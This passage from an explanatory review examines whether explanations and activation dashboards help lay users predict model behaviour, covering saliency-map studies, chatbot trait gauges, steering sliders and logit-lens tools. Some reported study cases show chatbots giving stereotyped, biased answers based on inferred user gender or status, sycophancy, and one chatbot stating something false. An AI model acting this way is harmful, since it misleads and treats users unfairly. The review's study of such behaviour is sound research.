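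Of the eight models tested, GPT-4 had the highest overall score at the 50% threshold (0.569, after rescaling) and the lowest at the 99% threshold (0.379). Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes are costly. The evidence for this is fairly thin, because the other seven models scored between 0.381 and 0.392 at the 99% threshold, and the scores were calculated from expectations generated by BERT, which imitated the respondents. The models are also several generations old.

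The individual examples are more persuasive. Llama-2, an open language model, correctly identified which position one football player would hold after a series of swaps. Respondents who saw this became more confident that the model could solve a very similar problem, but it got that one wrong. Their confidence would have been reasonable if a human had given the first answer, because a person who can follow one player through the swaps can usually follow another.

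Practice with feedback might correct such expectations. In *Won't You See My Neighbor?*, Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022) asked whether untrained people could learn to predict an image classifier's mistakes. They recruited 149 crowd workers, about two-thirds of whom had no experience with image classifiers. The classifier labelled photographs as related to baseball or not, and most of the unrelated ones showed other sports. Participants predicted its answer for 60 photographs, in three blocks of 20, and learned the actual answer after each prediction.

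The group that saw only the photographs predicted, on average, 12.0 answers correctly in the first block, 13.4 in the second and 12.8 in the third. The researchers had chosen the photographs so that the classifier was right on 14 in each block. Someone who always predicted that it would be right would therefore have beaten the group's average in every block. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, people also did not learn to predict a classifier over several trials. An hour or so of experience is evidently a weak substitute for knowing what a classifier responds to, so a good display could still help a lot.

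### The husky and the wolf

The best-known evidence that an explanation can help comes from an experiment on a real version of the snow classifier. The evidence is indirect for activation displays, because the explanations showed which parts of an image influenced the model's output rather than its activations. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, in which all of the wolves and none of the huskies had snow behind them. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

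The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one machine learning course, so they were not lay users. They saw ten predictions, eight of them correct. The classifier misclassified a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing the explanations. The number who trusted it fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background rose from 12 to 25.

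The explanations clearly highlighted the snow, but their benefit is hard to measure because every participant saw them. There was no comparison group that simply thought about the photographs again. The two mistakes were also strong clues, and 12 students had already mentioned snow before seeing any explanation. An activation display would have helped less than the explanations did, since it would look the same for both of the invented classifiers.

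Ribeiro and colleagues also tested crowd workers with no expertise in machine learning, this time asking about a new kind of input. Two text classifiers sorted documents into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The original classifier scored 94.0% on messages from the same online discussion groups as its training data, but 57.3% on a new collection of websites. It relied on clues such as author names and message headers, which did not help on the websites. The researchers had removed many of these clues from the second classifier's training data. It scored lower on the discussion groups (88.6%) but higher on the websites (69.0%).

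The workers saw up to six influential words from each of six documents and chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. In each version of the experiment, with 100 workers, most chose the second classifier. They would have chosen the wrong one if they had gone by accuracy on the familiar messages.

In another experiment, workers marked words that the original classifier should ignore, and the researchers retrained it without those words. After three rounds of about 3.6 minutes each, the retrained classifiers did much better on the websites, which the workers had never seen.

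This result is encouraging because people without training used explanations to judge generalisation correctly. But the task suited them unusually well, since the explanations consisted of ordinary words and anyone can see that an author's name has little to do with atheism. To make the same judgement from an activation display, people would first have to work out what each feature responded to, which is itself unreliable. The study also had no group that chose between the classifiers without explanations, so it is unclear how many workers would have succeeded anyway.

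### Noticing features without predicting the output

*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) compared people's predictions of a network's output with and without saliency maps. The 64 participants had a technical background, but the researchers did not control for knowledge of machine learning. The network could recognise 20 kinds of object, and participants had to predict whether it would detect a cat in seven photographs and a horse in seven others. Before each prediction, they looked at 12 similar photographs that the network had classified, some of them wrongly. Half of the participants also saw saliency maps for these examples, but nobody saw one for the photograph they had to judge.

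People who saw the maps predicted correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for people who didn't (p = 0.045). Over 14 photographs, the difference is less than one extra correct answer. The maps had a much larger effect on what people said about the network. Of the features mentioned by people who saw maps, 83.9% were things a map could highlight, such as ears, legs or an outline, compared with 54.6% for people who didn't. The group without maps more often mentioned general properties such as the background or colour.

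The low scores are even less impressive given the photographs the researchers chose. The network reported the animal in ten of the 14, correctly in six and wrongly in four, so someone who answered yes every time would have scored 71%. Participants were good at predicting the network's correct detections (79.4%), but they did worse than chance on its false detections and its misses. They expected the network to be right in 67.3% of cases, but it was right in only 42.9%. The maps did not change their confidence.

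Alqaraawi and colleagues suggest several reasons why noticing features helped so little. A map shows where the network found evidence in one photograph, but not how much the score would change without that evidence. When the network misses an animal, there may be little evidence to highlight. A map also can't highlight contrast or lighting, because these are properties of the whole picture, and it may even draw attention away from them.

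The photographs came from a standard collection of the same kind as the training data, so the study did not test predictions on a new kind of input. The researchers chose photographs with middling scores because pilot participants had found high-scoring ones easy and those near the decision threshold almost impossible. People would probably have predicted more answers correctly on a typical mixture, but the maps would not necessarily have helped them more.

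The lead researcher, Alqaraawi, later reported four user studies in his doctoral thesis, *Understanding the Role of Explanations in Computer Vision Applications* (2022). He concludes that saliency maps can help people predict a network's behaviour, "but only moderately". One study compared several kinds of map and included adversarial images, which are altered to mislead the network. He warns that the regions some methods highlight could be misleading.

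### Cues that nobody suspects

In the husky experiment, people had good reason to suspect the snow. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied what happens when people don't know which spurious cue to look for. A spurious cue goes with the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to it. For example, the researchers pasted a hospital's tag onto every hand X-ray of a child who had not reached puberty, and a network learned to use the tag as a sign of age.

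The study used three cues: a tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. To confirm that a network relied on a cue, the researchers added the cue to images from other categories. They counted the network as unreliable if adding the cue switched its answer to the cue's associated category more than 85% of the time, and as sound if the rate was below 10% for every cue.

The researchers compared the explanations for unreliable and sound networks on images without the cue. Users who do not know that the tag matters are in this situation, because they have no reason to look for an X-ray that has one. None of the methods could conclusively reveal the problem in these conditions. A saliency map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the picture. Saliency methods also sometimes made a sound network appear to depend on a cue when it did not.

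In the accompanying experiment, 200 people rated whether they would recommend a network that recognised dog breeds, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine learning model and 74% had interacted with one, so this sample, too, was not purely lay. The researchers warned only some participants about possible spurious cues. Participants saw the network's predictions either alone or with one of three kinds of explanation: saliency maps, the training images that had most influenced a prediction, or scores for how much the network relied on particular concepts.

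None of the three explanations helped people detect that a network relied on a spurious cue unless they had been warned, and even then only the concept scores helped, and only for visible cues. Of the three, concept scores are the closest to an activation display. Researchers produce them by choosing a concept, finding a direction for it in the network's activations, and measuring how sensitive the output is to that direction. The method can therefore test for a cue such as the hospital tag only if someone has already thought of it.

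This helps to reconcile the husky experiment with the later results. An explanation can help people confirm a suspicion about something visible, and many of the students already had the right suspicion after seeing the two revealing mistakes. An explanation is much less likely to alert people to a problem they haven't thought of. Such alerts matter more than confirmation for predictions about new inputs, because people usually don't know in advance how those inputs will differ.

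### The closest test of an activation display

The other half of Glasgow and colleagues' baseball experiment came closer to testing activations. In the second and third blocks, one group also saw four "neighbours" of each photograph, the photographs that the network represented most similarly. To find them, the researchers reduced each photograph's 4,096 activations to a point on a two-dimensional map and picked the nearest points. The neighbours gave participants indirect information about how the network had grouped the images, although participants did not see the activations themselves.

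| Group | First block (no neighbours) | Second block | Third block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 12.0 | 13.4 | 12.8 |
| Photograph with neighbours | 12.3 | 13.9 | 14.3 |

By the third block, the neighbours helped people make 1.5 more correct predictions out of 20. This is a larger gain in percentage points than the saliency maps gave, although the tasks are too different to compare directly. People did better when more of the neighbours belonged to the category the classifier would choose. They also wrote more about the classifier and less about the details of the photograph, and some usefully revised their ideas. One participant first expected bats and gloves to matter most, then decided that the field and the players' uniforms were more important.

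The improved score of 14.3 was still only 0.3 above what someone would get by always expecting the classifier to be correct. Even at the same score, people's predictions could reflect more insight than that strategy, which never identifies a mistake. The average score alone doesn't show how many of the classifier's mistakes people foresaw.

Seeing the neighbours also made people less accurate at judging the photographs. Before seeing any neighbours, this group correctly judged whether a photograph was about baseball 98.9% of the time. Their accuracy then fell to 92.4% and 93.4%, while the other group stayed at about 98%. Glasgow and colleagues suggest that people were starting to judge photographs as the classifier did. That may help people predict a classifier, but it would be a serious drawback if they also had to catch its mistakes.

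Seeing the neighbours did not make people overconfident. Those who saw them were more accurate than the other group but slightly less confident, averaging 4.75 compared with 4.89 on a scale from 1 to 7. Feedback after every photograph may have helped, as in the 2020 experiments on single units.

All the photographs came from one collection, so even this experiment tested predictions about familiar kinds of image. None of the experiments described here showed lay users a network's activations and then asked them to predict its behaviour on a new kind of input. The crowd workers who judged the religion classifiers faced a new kind of input, but they saw influential words rather than activations. The baseball participants received information from activations, but their inputs were familiar. Predicting a chatbot's traits from a dashboard is a separate task.

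### When a good explanation meets unfamiliar data

An explanation that works well on familiar inputs can fail when the mixture of inputs changes. Pan Li (2026) formalises this point in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*. Suppose someone uses an explanation to make predictions instead of running the model. The explanation does almost as well as the model on familiar data, but is systematically wrong on some group of inputs. If new data contain more of that group, the error becomes visible.

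The second classifier from the invented example, which relies mainly on the snout, illustrates this. Suppose it classifies every photograph correctly, both familiar and new, and a viewer explains it with the rule "snow means wolf". Among the familiar photographs, the rule is wrong only for the 2% that show wolves on grass. In a new collection, 30% of the photographs show wolves on grass and the other 70% have the same mixture as before. The rule is now wrong for 31.4% of the photographs (30% plus 2% of 70%).

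Li's theorem gives a minimum for this extra error:

extra error ≥ λδ − ε

Here λ is the share of new inputs taken from the problem group, δ is the average extra error in that group, and ε is the largest difference in average error between the explanation and the model on familiar data. In the example, λ is 0.3, δ is 1 and ε is 0.02, so the extra error must be at least 0.28, and it is actually 0.314.

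The theorem shows only that an explanation can fail under a shift. It assumes that the problem group exists and that the new data move towards it. If the new collection had contained fewer wolves on grass, the viewer's rule would have done better than before. A very small shift also produces only a small failure, because the minimum grows in proportion to λ.

In the plain-language summary, Li makes the stronger claim that the shift leaves the true model unchanged. But under the theorem, the model's average error can change by up to λ times the largest possible error, which is at least as much as the extra error guaranteed for the explanation. In the wolf example, the classifier stays accurate only by assumption.

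A simulation in the same paper shows why familiar data may not reveal which explanation to trust. Li generated 10,000 credit scores from a simple formula with four inputs and trained several kinds of model on them. All the models had low error, but a standard measure of each input's importance gave results that varied by model. For two of them, it reversed the ranking of missed payments and credit use. The two wolf classifiers pose the same problem because they agree on every wolf in snow but give different weight to the snow.

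Li proposes collecting many explanations that fit the data about equally well instead of relying on one. For the wolf photographs, these would include both "snow means wolf" and "a snout means wolf". Seeing both could help viewers realise that the familiar photographs are not enough to predict how the model will classify photographs taken on grass. Li developed the method for tables of data and leaves the question of whether people find such explanations useful to future work.

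## What chatbot dashboards change in their users

To benefit from a chatbot dashboard, people have to use a few gauges with everyday labels to predict how a system that can discuss almost anything will behave. Few researchers have tested whether they can. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) lists eleven interfaces for inspecting or changing a network's internals, and classes only three as intended for lay users. Chen and colleagues built one, and Karny and colleagues built the other two.

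### How activations become a gauge

The dashboard by Chen and colleagues shows what the chatbot has inferred about its user. Each reading comes from a linear probe, a small classifier that multiplies every activation by a learned weight, adds the results and turns the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x·θ))

Here x is the activation vector and θ is the list of weights. For the activations (2, 1) and the weights (1, −0.5), the weighted sum is 1.5 and the gauge reads 82%. A sum of zero gives 50%. In the study's chatbot, the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat, x has 5,120 entries.

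A probe learns its weights from conversations with users whose age, gender, education and socioeconomic status are known. Chen and colleagues could not find a suitable collection, so they had language models play the users in 13,900 conversations. They added the unfinished sentence "I think the age of this user is" (or the equivalent for another attribute) to each conversation and trained the probes on the activations at its last token. The probes were right 94% to 98% of the time on role-played conversations held out of training. Real users may be harder to classify, because a language model told to play a teenager is likely to make the user's age obvious.

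A trait score describes the chatbot instead of the user. To find the direction for empathy, Karny and colleagues gave a small open model pairs of opposite system prompts, one asking for compassion and the other for detachment, and collected its replies to 40 questions. A second language model rated the replies so that the researchers could discard those that did not show the intended trait. They then averaged the activations for each side and subtracted one average from the other. The result is the direction b. If a is the activation vector at the last token of a user's system prompt, the trait score is

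s = a·b / |b|

where |b| is the length of b.

Suppose a layer has only two units, whose average activations are (4, 5) for flattering replies and (1, 1) for honest ones. The direction b is the difference between them, (3, 4), which has length 5. A system prompt with activations (2, 1) scores (2 × 3 + 1 × 4) / 5, or 2. To get the gauge reading, Karny and colleagues divide this score by the highest one they obtained from prompts written to express the trait as strongly as possible. If the highest score was 8, the gauge reads 25%.

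The display may put the dividing line between opposite traits in the wrong place. It labels positive scores "sycophantic" and negative ones "honest", but the formula measures from the point where all activations are zero, which may not lie between the two groups of replies. In this example, the average honest reply scores 1.4, so it would count as sycophantic. The real scores come from system prompts, so the example does not show that the display's labels were wrong, but it does show that someone needs to check where zero falls.

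Karny and colleagues tested whether the scores for each trait rose in a straight line with the strength of the trait in the system prompt. For each trait, they had a language model write 25 system prompts at five levels of strength. R², the share of the variation in scores that the level accounts for, was between 0.73 and 0.90 for empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity, but only 0.57 or slightly less for sycophancy and encouragement, and 0.34 for hallucination (making things up). These figures may be slightly too high, since the researchers used the same test to choose which layer to read. Shorter prompts also gave more extreme scores than longer ones with the same meaning.

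Karny and colleagues suggest that the hallucination score did badly because hallucination is hard to provoke consistently. Even a perfect R² would show only that the score follows the strength of an instruction. To find out whether a chatbot with a high hallucination score makes more false statements, one would have to count them.

### Seeing what the chatbot assumes

On the 2024 dashboard, each of the four attributes begins as "unknown" and then shows the chatbot's most likely guess with a percentage. Users can also pin an attribute, for example by setting gender to male. The software then shifts the chatbot's activations in the corresponding direction, and the chatbot answers again.

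Chen and colleagues tested these controls on 30 questions per attribute, with GPT-4 judging which of two answers matched which setting. GPT-4 was right for 93% to 100% of the questions, compared with 80% to 93% when they pushed the activations along the directions that the gauges use. They therefore used separate directions for reading and control, so the gauge and the setting beside it do not measure and change exactly the same thing.

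The 19 participants were not typical of the public. Sixteen were students or researchers, nine had doctorates, and most came from science or technology. They asked a chatbot for help with a party outfit, a travel itinerary and an exercise plan. They used an ordinary chat window for one task, a dashboard they could only read for another, and the full dashboard for the third.

Eight participants were surprised that the chatbot made assumptions about them at all, or that those assumptions were so accurate. After six turns, the gauges for age, gender and education were right 78% of the time. Averaged over all turns, they were right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). But a gauge can be wrong about the user and still correctly show what the chatbot assumes. One man's gauge showed him as female, and the chatbot was suggesting dresses. Comparing a gauge with the user's real age or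 gender therefore doesn't measure how well it reflects the chatbot's assumptions.

Nearly half of the participants found biased answers. The man who had been offered dresses asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, then set his socioeconomic status to low, and the chatbot shortened the trip to eight days. Three people got longer and more detailed answers when they set their gender to male. These participants found the bias by changing a setting and comparing the answers, which supports the intervention view more than the view that a gauge is enough. But a single comparison is weak evidence, because many chatbots word their answers differently each time even when the settings stay the same.

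Ten participants connected their trust in the chatbot to the accuracy of its picture of them, and some trusted it more when the picture was right. Others lost trust when they discovered stereotypes. A woman who got better answers as a "man" said "it felt like there was an extra filter over it". These changes in trust are encouraging for the access view, but the participants were judging the chatbot partly by whether it had guessed who they were. A chatbot can correctly infer a traveller's age and education and still recommend a hotel that doesn't exist. The study did not measure the quality of the advice, so it cannot show whether people's trust became more justified.

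The controls also made participants feel more in charge. Five compared them favourably with describing themselves in a prompt. On seven-point scales, participants' desire to see the chatbot's model of them averaged 6.11, and their desire to use the controls averaged 6.00. They were also significantly more willing to use the dashboard than the ordinary chat window. They filled in the questionnaire only after using the ordinary window and the full dashboard, so the ratings don't separate the effect of seeing the gauges from that of changing them. Five participants felt uncomfortable seeing the chatbot's inferences, and seven worried about privacy.

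### Guessing a chatbot's character

The 2025 experiment by Karny and colleagues had 80 participants, aged 20 to 69, from the survey site Prolific. They had to live in the United States, speak English and own a computer. The researchers report no test of their technical knowledge, so "lay" here means members of the public.

Each participant wrote a system prompt for an emotional support chatbot, then guessed from 0 to 10 how strongly it would express each of eight traits. Then 42 participants saw their chatbot's trait scores on a sunburst chart. Its inner ring has a green section for desirable traits, a red one for harmful traits and a grey one for neutral traits. The wedges extending outwards from the ring are longer for higher scores. The other 38 saw only definitions of the traits. Everyone could then talk to their chatbot for ten minutes and revise the prompt.

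The sunburst has 16 labels, two for each trait, such as "empathetic" and "unempathetic". No chatbot scored above zero for "toxic", which left 15 labels to analyse. People's guesses correlated with the scores for all 15, so they had some idea which prompts would score higher. But their average guess differed significantly from the average score for 11 of them. They expected their chatbots to score higher than they did for being empathetic, encouraging, honest and funny, and lower for being sycophantic and serious.

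Karny and colleagues compared people's guesses about their chatbots with the display's own scores. Nobody measured the chatbots' behaviour, so the comparison does not establish their conclusion that people systematically misjudge how their chatbots will behave. For example, if three people guess 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and the scores are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the guesses correlate perfectly but are all 0.3 too high. The people might be too optimistic, or the scale might be off by 0.3. A full wedge represents the most extreme prompts the researchers could generate, whereas a participant who gives a chatbot 9 out of 10 for empathy probably has ordinary conversations in mind. Karny and colleagues also say that converting coarse ratings to the display's scale may have made the guesses look more extreme than they were.

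The count of 11 labels also exaggerates how many separate mistakes people made, because it comes from eight guesses, each of which the researchers split into two opposite labels. For example, people's guesses for "hallucinatory" did not differ significantly from the scores, but their guesses for the opposite label, "factual", were much higher than the scores. Both results depend on the same guess and on the score with the weakest R², 0.34, so they are little evidence of whether people were right.

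The experiment also could not show whether the display makes people more accurate, because everyone guessed before seeing any scores. It measured the gap between expectation and behaviour but did not test whether anything closed it, yet *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods for working with model internals, cites the study as showing that such tools can do so.

### More trust, but the same chatbots

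Other results do compare people who saw the sunburst with people who did not:

| Measure | Saw the display | Did not | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot afterwards (1 to 7) | 5.60 | 5.13 | .042 |
| Satisfaction with the finished character (1 to 7) | 6.21 | 5.97 | .315 |
| Different system prompts written | 1.64 | 1.58 | .783 |
| Messages sent | 8.19 | 9.13 | .452 |

The finished chatbots had similar trait scores in both groups, and people who saw the display felt no better able to predict unintended behaviour. They still rated its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 and their wish to see it again at 6.05. Nobody saw a different display, so a sunburst with random scores might have received similar ratings.

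The difference in trust is modest, at 0.46 standard deviations, and there are reasons to doubt that the display caused it. The groups did not differ significantly in how much their trust changed during the conversation (p = .437). People who saw the display already trusted their chatbots slightly more before the conversation. That initial difference was not statistically significant, but it could account for part of the later one.

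Trust was also the only significant result among seven comparisons involving answers given after the conversation. If the display had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be about 30% (1 − 0.95⁷). The tests overlap, so this estimate is rough, but a p-value of .042 would not be significant after the usual corrections for multiple tests.

The failure to find other effects is inconclusive too. An experiment with about 40 people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.6 standard deviations, so a smaller benefit could easily go unnoticed. Most people also wrote just one or two prompts, so the display had little chance to influence their revisions.

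Karny and colleagues think the display raised trust, without making people overconfident, by showing them that their instructions had a measurable effect. If so, people trusted the chatbot more because they could see its design process, whether or not it deserved that trust. The researchers also suggest that people may need prompts to stop and think about the chart, or highlights showing which words in their instructions produced a score. Besides the short session and easy task, they acknowledge that they used a language model to judge the replies and that their simple method of finding directions may be less accurate than a trained probe.

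One participant's experience shows how a display could help. The participant had explicitly asked for honesty, but the sunburst indicated that the chatbot was not prioritising it, and the chatbot then said something false. The study did not record how often a low honesty score came before a false statement, so this one case does not establish whether the gauge is a useful warning.

### When the gauge is also the answer key

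In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) tested whether a display changes people's ratings. They used a larger model and six traits, and all six scores had an R² of at least 0.90. Their formula divides by |b|² instead of |b|. In the two-unit example, this would lower the score from 2 to 0.4 and the highest possible score from 8 to 1.6, so the gauge would still read 25%.

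The 246 participants, again from Prolific, each had two ten-minute conversations with chatbots whose system prompts the researchers had written. Nobody saw scores during the first. During the second, 81 people again saw no scores, 85 saw a fixed sunburst calculated from the system prompt, and 80 saw a sunburst that changed after every message. The changing version came with a chart of each trait over time and highlighted the trait that had just changed most. Participants rated the six traits before and after each conversation, and the researchers compared these ratings with the scores:

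error = √(average of (rating − score)²)

Ratings and scores run from −1 to 1, so someone whose ratings are 0.6 away from the score on every trait has an error of 0.6. Before the first conversation, the average error was 0.57 for an ordinary assistant and 0.63 for a role-playing character. Afterwards, it rose to 0.63 and 0.71. Karny and colleagues take this as evidence that seeing a chatbot's replies does not help people understand its underlying behaviour. The same result would appear if people had understood the replies well but the scores were inaccurate.

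In the second conversation, people who saw either display came 0.36 standard deviations closer to the average score than people who saw none (p = .008). The changing display helped more than the fixed one, by 0.32 standard deviations (p = .037). The benefit was concentrated among people talking to the role-playing character, whose scores also varied more.

This is better evidence than the 2025 study provides, because it compares ratings with and without a display. But the scores shown to participants were also used as the correct answers, so people who saw them would rate more accurately even if the scores misrepresented the chatbot. Karny and colleagues reply that participants were not simply copying the answer, because they had to form an impression of the whole conversation. That is a fair point about the mental work involved, and it shows that members of the public can follow such a display,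 but not that the display described the chatbot accurately.

One participant, P224, asked for advice about making friends and recording audiobooks, then described the chatbot as "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest possible rating for empathy. The gauge had stayed on the unempathetic side throughout, averaging −0.38. P224 had looked at it but preferred to judge the replies directly. Karny and colleagues treat the rating as a large mistake, although they agree that the replies seemed supportive on the surface. But the gauge may have been wrong instead. They could have tested this by asking independent readers to rate the replies, or by checking whether the chatbot went on to behave coldly.

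Karny and colleagues argue that a gauge can show users what they can't tell from the text, for instance that a chatbot is inclined to agree with them even when its reply doesn't sound flattering. The sycophancy gauge seems poorly suited to this. In simulated conversations with the assistant, messages designed to elicit sycophancy raised the sycophancy score by an average of only 0.06, while messages designed to elicit empathy raised the empathy score by 0.66. People watching the gauge for flattery might therefore see little change when they need a warning.

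The effect on trust differed from that in 2025. In the group without a display, trust rose by 0.27 points over the study and confidence in predicting the chatbot rose by 0.41. People who saw a display showed no increase in confidence. Karny and colleagues think the displays limited overconfidence, but a significant rise in one group and none in another does not prove that the groups differed. Participants in 2025 had also designed their own chatbots, while those in 2026 were given one, which may have affected how much they wanted to trust it. The two studies do not support a general claim that dashboards raise or lower trust.

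### Steering with sliders

Some tools let users change a model's activations without first displaying those activations on a gauge. *Steerable Chatbots* (2025) describes an exploratory study in which people could adjust a chatbot to their preferences with a slider from −100 to 100. Another version learned the setting from the conversation and displayed it as a percentage. The chatbot's output generally matched the preferences participants stated, which shows that the controls worked, but not that people understood what they were controlling.

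Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *DimSteer*, studied sliders for editing text. For each writing request, their software generates 30 drafts and finds the directions along which the activations for these drafts vary most. A language model compares drafts from the two ends of each direction and gives it a name, such as "Formality" or "Urgency". The user sees up to three of these as sliders. Moving one changes the activations h in one layer to

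h′ = h + α|h|v

where v is the slider's direction, with a length of 1, and α is its setting, from −1.5 to 1.5. If h is (3, 4), its length is 5. With v = (1, 0) and α = 0.2, the new activations are (4, 4). At the highest setting they are (10.5, 4), so the slider can add more than was there to begin with.

All 16 participants had experience writing prompts, and 13 used AI writing tools every day. They revised the same kinds of text with sliders and by typing instructions. The median rating for mental demand was 2 out of 7 with sliders and 5 with typing, and the average task took 3.22 minutes with sliders instead of 5.72. Participants felt equally successful with both methods. Fifteen of the 16 said they would not have thought to request the changes that the sliders offered.

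Participants did not clearly feel more in control with the method that took less effort. Nine felt more in control with the sliders and seven with typed instructions, and they split evenly on which they would choose for their own writing. Several wanted both, which the full tool allows, but the researchers had told participants to rely on the sliders during that part of the study.

Participants generally agreed that the labels described what the sliders did (median 5 out of 7). They were less sure that the sliders changed only what the labels described (median 4.5, not significantly above the neutral point of 4). Thirteen participants used a view that marked the differences between drafts. Comparing drafts is a sensible way to deal with an imperfect label, and it is easier than checking a trait gauge because users can see a slider's effect in the text.

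It is unclear how much of the benefit came from using activations, because Mallavarapu and Gu compared sliders with typing but not with sliders that rewrite the prompt. In a small additional test, eight people judged labels without using the sliders. They considered 81% of the labels derived from activations useful, compared with 84% of those proposed by a chatbot. The labels derived from activations were more often both useful and unexpected (29% compared with 17%).

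What people learn from a slider may not apply to their next text. The software finds new directions for every request, and Mallavarapu and Gu warn that a slider with the same name may behave differently in another task. Huang and colleagues note that steering in general works inconsistently on unfamiliar inputs and can change unrelated behaviour. After seeing the result, participants in the *DimSteer* study rated whether the text had changed as they expected, with a median of 5 out of 7. They were not asked to predict what a slider would do to a text they had not yet tried it on.

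## What people learn from tools that show a model's layers

A chatbot dashboard reduces a model's state to a few labelled gauges. Other tools show how a prediction develops from layer to layer, and some let users change the model's state partway through. These tools take longer to learn, so designers often add a tutorial. Several research teams have tested or questioned people after they used one of these tools.

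### Reading a layer as words

At the end of each run, a language model compares its final state, a list of numbers h, with a stored list of numbers for every token in its vocabulary. It scores a token by multiplying the matching entries and adding the products. *LLM Microscope* (2025) gives the formula for all the scores at once:

z = W_U h

Here W_U contains the stored lists and z contains the scores. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

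pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + …)

The logit lens carries out these two steps on the state at an earlier layer, as though the model had to answer there.

Suppose the vocabulary has only three words, with the lists (1.5, 0.5) for "France", (1, 1) for "Paris" and (1, −1) for "Rome". If the state at one layer is (2, 1), the scores are 3.5, 3 and 1, so the logit lens gives France 59%, Paris 36% and Rome 5%. If later layers add (0, 2), the final state is (2, 3), the scores are 4.5, 5 and −1, and Paris leads with 62%. A viewer who looked only at the earlier layer would have expected the wrong answer.

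The logit lens can also miss information. Suppose every state has a third entry, and all three words have a zero there. The entry then has no effect on the words in the display, but it could still affect what a later layer adds to the state.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that in one model the logit lens favoured some words over others until the very end of the network, and that it worked poorly on several other models. The paper's alternative, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer. However, Barez and colleagues point out that this correction is trained to match the model's final output, so it may hide the steps in between. Lincroft and colleagues use the logit lens in PatchLens, partly because a tuned lens must be trained separately for each model and adds a step that the model itself doesn't perform.

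### Moving a state between prompts

Even an accurate reading doesn't show whether the model uses what the lens finds. PatchLens users can test this with activation patching. In the example described earlier, one prompt leads up to naming the Eiffel Tower's city and the other to naming the Colosseum's. The model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, ending in "um". Each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so "um" is the first position where the model has the whole name.

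The patch takes three runs. In the first, the software saves the activations for the Eiffel Tower prompt. In the second, the model completes the Colosseum prompt with "Rome". The third run repeats the Colosseum prompt, but at layer 20 the software replaces the state at "um" with the saved state at "Tower". The model finishes the calculation from there and outputs "Paris".

PatchLens shows the third run as a new grid and colours the cells that changed. Only cells in later layers, at the same or later positions, can change, because the model never passes information backwards.

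This tests only one place in one pair of prompts, and other places might work too. Each layer adds to a running list of numbers, so the states at layers 19 and 21 probably hold much of the same information. PatchLens also offers a larger model with 126 layers, where a ten-token prompt would have 1,260 places to test. Researchers usually test many places and many pairs of prompts before drawing a general conclusion.

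The patch doesn't show exactly what the state contained, either. Its top words included both "France" and "Paris", so the state might have carried the city, the country or the identity of the tower. If both prompts had asked for the year of construction and the patched model had answered 1889, that would have suggested that the state carried the tower's identity.

### Three things a person might learn

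People who use a tool that shows a model's layers may learn three things, and learning one doesn't guarantee learning the others. They may learn general facts about how the model works, such as that it produces text one token at a time. They may learn to explain a particular output, such as why the patched model answered "Paris". They may also learn to predict new behaviour, such as which landmarks the model will get wrong.

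### Philosophers with a logit lens

Before building PatchLens, Lincroft and colleagues held a workshop for 13 philosophy graduate students with no background in machine learning research. The students followed a tutorial on the logit lens in a programming notebook and then investigated a question of their own.

Nine of the ten students who completed the exploration found signs of something interesting. One was looking for gender stereotypes and gave the model the pattern "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Several earlier layers ranked "steward" highly, but the last layer's top prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". Another student tested a "roses are red" rhyme and found that the middle layers predicted near-rhymes that were not English words.

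These students had made some progress towards explaining an output, but they struggled to generalise from one prompt. The student who found "steward" was "not sure how I could use this to draw firm conclusions". Doing so would have required testing many occupations, with the genders in both orders, and a rule for deciding what counted as a stereotype. Another student generated many variations but had too many graphs to read. Several wanted to intervene as well as observe, which is one reason PatchLens includes patching.

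Many students in the workshop were confused to learn that the model predicts a next token at every position in the prompt, because a chatbot shows only one reply. Most said they understood more about how language models produce text, but some became less confident in explaining it. One student with a computer science background reported understanding "a lot less".

Lincroft and colleagues regard the drop in confidence as a healthy correction, since the students whose ratings fell had been the most confident at the start and were making competent observations. That is plausible, but people who start near the top of a rating scale have more room to fall than to rise. The researchers did not test the students' knowledge, so they could not check whether the lower ratings were more accurate.

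### Learning the parts with Transformer Explainer

Lincroft and colleagues later compared PatchLens with Transformer Explainer, a web page that shows the parts of GPT-2, a small language model, as it runs. Users follow their own text through the model, open a component to see its calculations, and adjust settings such as temperature.

Such a tool can show that temperature, which people often describe as a control for creativity, only changes how evenly the model spreads its probabilities. The model divides each score by the temperature before applying softmax. In the example with three words, a temperature of 2 would change the first set of probabilities from 59%, 36% and 5% to 48%, 38% and 14%. "Rome" becomes more likely even though its original score is the same.

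*Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested its page against a blog post and a video series on the same topics. The 90 participants were interested in generative AI but said they did not understand it. About 30% had a background in computer science or information technology, so by a stricter definition not all of them were lay users. Each person studied one of the three resources for up to 45 minutes, then answered seven multiple-choice questions without looking back at it.

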